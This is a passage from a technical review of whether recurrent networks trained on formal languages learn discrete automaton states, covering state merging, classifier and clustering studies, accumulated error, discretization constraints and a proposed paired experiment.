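Their explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two histories require the same outputs from now on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other history's hidden vector towards the first also moves its output towards the correct answer, so gradient descent tends to pull the two together. In a simplified model of this interaction, two vectors merge if the histories have the same correct outputs after every continuation in the data and

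C < N · G^(n − m)

Here N is the number of those continuations, m is the length of the shorter history, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and C is an unknown constant. If G is 0.5, adding one symbol to both histories helps as much as doubling N. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged had the same correct outputs.

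The condition predicts that merging needs enough data and small enough initial weights, and the experiments support this. Among runs that fitted the training set, accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% at a boundary. On the 50% side, the network kept its tree. Random automata with up to seven states gave similar results.

Both readings could therefore be right, under different conditions. A complete tree for strings of up to ten symbols has 2,047 nodes, so a network that can only pass on one of 50 centroids cannot represent it. If ordinary training would have stopped at the tree, the constraint must lead to a different solution. The constraint may change little at the second level when ordinary training merges states anyway, but it could still matter at the third, because even the successful parity networks kept redundant states, mainly for short histories.

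Factors other than discreteness also favour general rules. The larger relaxed controllers of Papazov and colleagues had enough states to represent wrong machines that match every training recording, but most still learned to handle the longest inputs tested. The researchers attribute this to a bias in gradient descent that they can't yet explain.

### Coarser or finer than the true automaton

Two large studies compared hidden states directly with the states of the true automaton, and their results seem to conflict. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on about 500 random languages whose minimal DFAs had up to 14 states, using 1,000 strings for each language. It also trained classifiers to recover the DFA's current state from the hidden vector. Linear classifiers did as well as nonlinear ones, but both got worse as the DFAs grew.

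Classification accuracy improved when Michalenko and colleagues merged a few of the DFA's states, choosing at each step the pair that raised accuracy most. In a language of simple email addresses, for example, this joined two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. Any merger makes classification easier because it leaves fewer states to choose from, but these mergers helped more than random ones. They conclude that the networks use a coarser version of the minimal automaton.

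A network that recognizes the language exactly can't merge states of the minimal DFA, so either the networks had not learned the languages exactly, or the hidden vectors contained distinctions that the classifiers missed. The first seems more likely, because 1,000 strings is not much for a DFA with 14 states, and even an oversized nonlinear classifier never reached zero error on its own training data.

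In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) trained Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 languages, using 50,000 strings of 1 to 15 symbols for each language. They analysed the 1,350 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy. For LSTMs, they included the cell state. In 91% of these networks, a linear classifier recovered the true state from every sampled vector.

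They also clustered the vectors without using the true states, and scored the ambiguity of each cluster as

−Σ p_q · log p_q

where p_q is the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to true state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of true states. The score is 0 for a pure cluster and 1 for an even mixture of all the states. In a four-state automaton, a cluster with 90% of its vectors from one state and 10% from another scores 0.23.

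With eight times as many clusters as true states, all the k-means clusters were pure in 58% of the networks. Mean shift at its finest setting produced all pure clusters in 99%, but it found up to 1,500 clusters among roughly 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are almost bound to be pure. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues plotted, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96.

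Well-trained networks mostly keep the true states apart but spread each one over several clusters. Their states are therefore finer than those of the minimal automaton, as van Rossem and Saxe also found. Michalenko and colleagues found coarser states, which is consistent with this if their networks were less well trained.

The arrangement of states also depends on the initial weights. Muškardin and colleagues built some networks by hand from known automata, added noise to the weights and then trained them. K-means found only pure clusters in 90 of the 95 networks that reached 100% accuracy. The comparison with the 58% is not quite fair, because the larger group included less accurate networks, but it suggests that networks trained on the same language can organize their hidden states differently.

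Outside regular languages, there is less reason to expect discrete states. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) cites a study of recurrent networks that imitate hidden Markov models, and notes that a discrete process can produce continuous neural states. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. On a task with 16 states, one model found the right final state even though many of the correct intermediate states were hardly detectable through its output layer. Those states may have been present in another form, but correct answers do not show that a model went through the expected states.

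### Accumulated error in ordinary networks

A failure on long strings can come from a wrong rule or from accumulated error. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, give a neat argument that the two are separate. Take a sequence of inputs that should return every state to itself, such as two 1s in parity. If the network's update is affine (a matrix times the old vector, plus a fixed vector), the effect of the whole sequence is also affine, F(h) = Ah + b. An exact network returns the vectors c₁ and c₂ of two states to themselves, so F(c₁) = c₁ and F(c₂) = c₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

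A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂

An error along the direction from one state to the other therefore does not shrink. The network can follow the right rule perfectly and still be unable to remove such errors. Rounding would remove small ones without changing the rule.

Some networks with tanh units learn to correct errors in their hidden state without the discrete training that would enforce this. Chung and colleagues trained networks on parity, counting modulo 6 and tracking the order of three objects, using sequences of up to 60 symbols. Their best tanh networks still had at least 90% accuracy on all three tasks at 1,000 symbols, while most affine networks failed much earlier. Noise added to the tanh networks' hidden state shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. A nonlinear update doesn't guarantee this correction, though, since the hidden states of Zeng and colleagues' sigmoid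 networks drifted.

A network that fails on long strings can even contain an exact automaton. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied networks with the update

hₜ = R(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ)

where R is a product of reflections, which leave the length of the vector unchanged. Howe trained them on sequences of 32 symbols. When the task was to follow one of five objects through a series of shuffles, median accuracy was 100% at the 32nd symbol and 20% at the 512th, which is no better than guessing.

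Howe then set b to zero in the trained networks without retraining them, which is essentially the repair test from the parity example. In 18 of 20 networks with the minimum number of reflections, across four tasks, accuracy at the 512th symbol rose above 90%. Short-string accuracy survived in all 49 networks that had fitted the training length, although Howe had predicted that it depended on b and would collapse without it.

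Training could also hide a solution that a network started with. Howe initialized some networks at exact solutions with b at zero. During training b grew, and accuracy at the 512th symbol fell to 50% on parity and 23% on the five objects. Setting b back to zero restored accuracy to 100%.

Only one or two of five parity networks recovered when they had more reflections than necessary, and counting modulo 3 usually failed even when b was absent from the start. Deleting b is not a discreteness constraint. Still, Howe's networks show that networks can behave very differently on long strings while following the same rule.

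### Apparent changes under discrete training

Adding thresholds after training damaged Zeng and colleagues' network, but this is weak evidence that training with thresholds produces a different algorithm. A network of the same kind, also trained without thresholds, yielded the correct automaton when restarted from its cluster centres, which suggests that it had already learned the right rule. The network trained with thresholds probably uses the same rule, with different state vectors that don't drift.

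Saturation under noise is similar. If Merrill and Tsilivis are right, long ordinary training also pushes units towards their extremes, and noise only makes this more reliable. But the L1 penalty that Oliva and Lago-Fernández used alongside the noise silences units, so it could change which distinctions a network keeps.

The bracket counter is a better candidate for a real change in what the network learns, since adding centroids and peepholes together moved the count in Wang and Niepert's LSTM from the hidden state to the cell state. The LSTMs with and without these additions may still group histories by the same count, at least at the depths they saw in training, so they could be using the same algorithm and storing the count in different places. But it isn't obvious that removing small errors from the plain LSTM would let its hidden state distinguish 20 levels of nesting.

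Comparisons between two discrete methods are more informative, because drift can't explain the difference. DOLCE's advantage over rigid quantization means the two constraints must sometimes have led to different automata. The penalty of Frasconi and colleagues also seems to have changed what the network learned, since it removed mistakes even on short strings in their single-network comparison.

With as little training data as Das and Mozer had, many small automata fit the data, and constraining the hidden states to be discrete helps determine which one training finds. With enough data to rule out the alternatives, ordinary and constrained networks more often seem to learn the same language, though they differ in their redundant states and amounts of error.

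### A paired experiment

To separate the two readings properly, one would train networks that differ only in the strength of the constraint. Take a memory-less network with learned centroids, and let u be the vector from its ordinary update and r the nearest centroid. The network passes on

hₜ = (1 − λ)u + λr

With λ = 0 this is an ordinary network, and with λ = 1 it is fully discrete. The experiment would then go as follows:

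1. Choose random initial weights and an order of training strings. Train one network for each of several values of λ from 0 to 1, with the same weights, strings and order. Repeat this for many choices of initial weights.
2. For comparison, train a second network with λ = 0 from each set of initial weights, but shuffle the strings. This measures how much two ordinary runs differ anyway.
3. Extract an automaton from every network with the same method, such as state merging. For λ = 1, the exact automaton is also available, so one can check how well the extraction method works.
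4. Compare the networks at all three levels. For the third, take pairs of histories and record whether each network puts them in the same state.
5. Apply the repair test to every network that fails on long strings.

Step 4 should distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. In the first, one network only has redundant states. For example, on strings of up to 15 symbols, the counting network splits each of the rounded network's two states into eight, but it never gives the same state to two histories that the rounded network separates. In the second, each network gives the same state to some histories that the other separates, so the two organize their memory differently.

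The experiment needs at least two training sets, one large enough that only one small automaton fits it and one small enough that several do. If the automata from λ = 1 and λ = 0 differ no more than the automata from two ordinary runs, the first reading is right for that task. Under the second reading, the difference should be larger, probably on the smaller training set.

It would also be useful to take the trained ordinary networks and slowly raise λ as training continues. If the automaton stays the same, the discrete version is a good explanation of that network, even if discrete training from scratch would have produced a different automaton.

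Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Howe's method comes close, with the same architecture, data and training budget in both conditions, but it varied a term unrelated to discreteness. Mozer and colleagues compared the same architecture with and without a denoising loss, but didn't extract automata. Papazov and colleagues obtained provably correct controllers from both constrained and unconstrained networks, and these controllers are the same at the second level, but the networks differed in size and training settings.

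Hudák and colleagues train a discrete network to imitate an ordinary one. This shows how well a discrete network can copy an ordinary one, but not what the discrete network would have learned if it had been trained directly on the original task.
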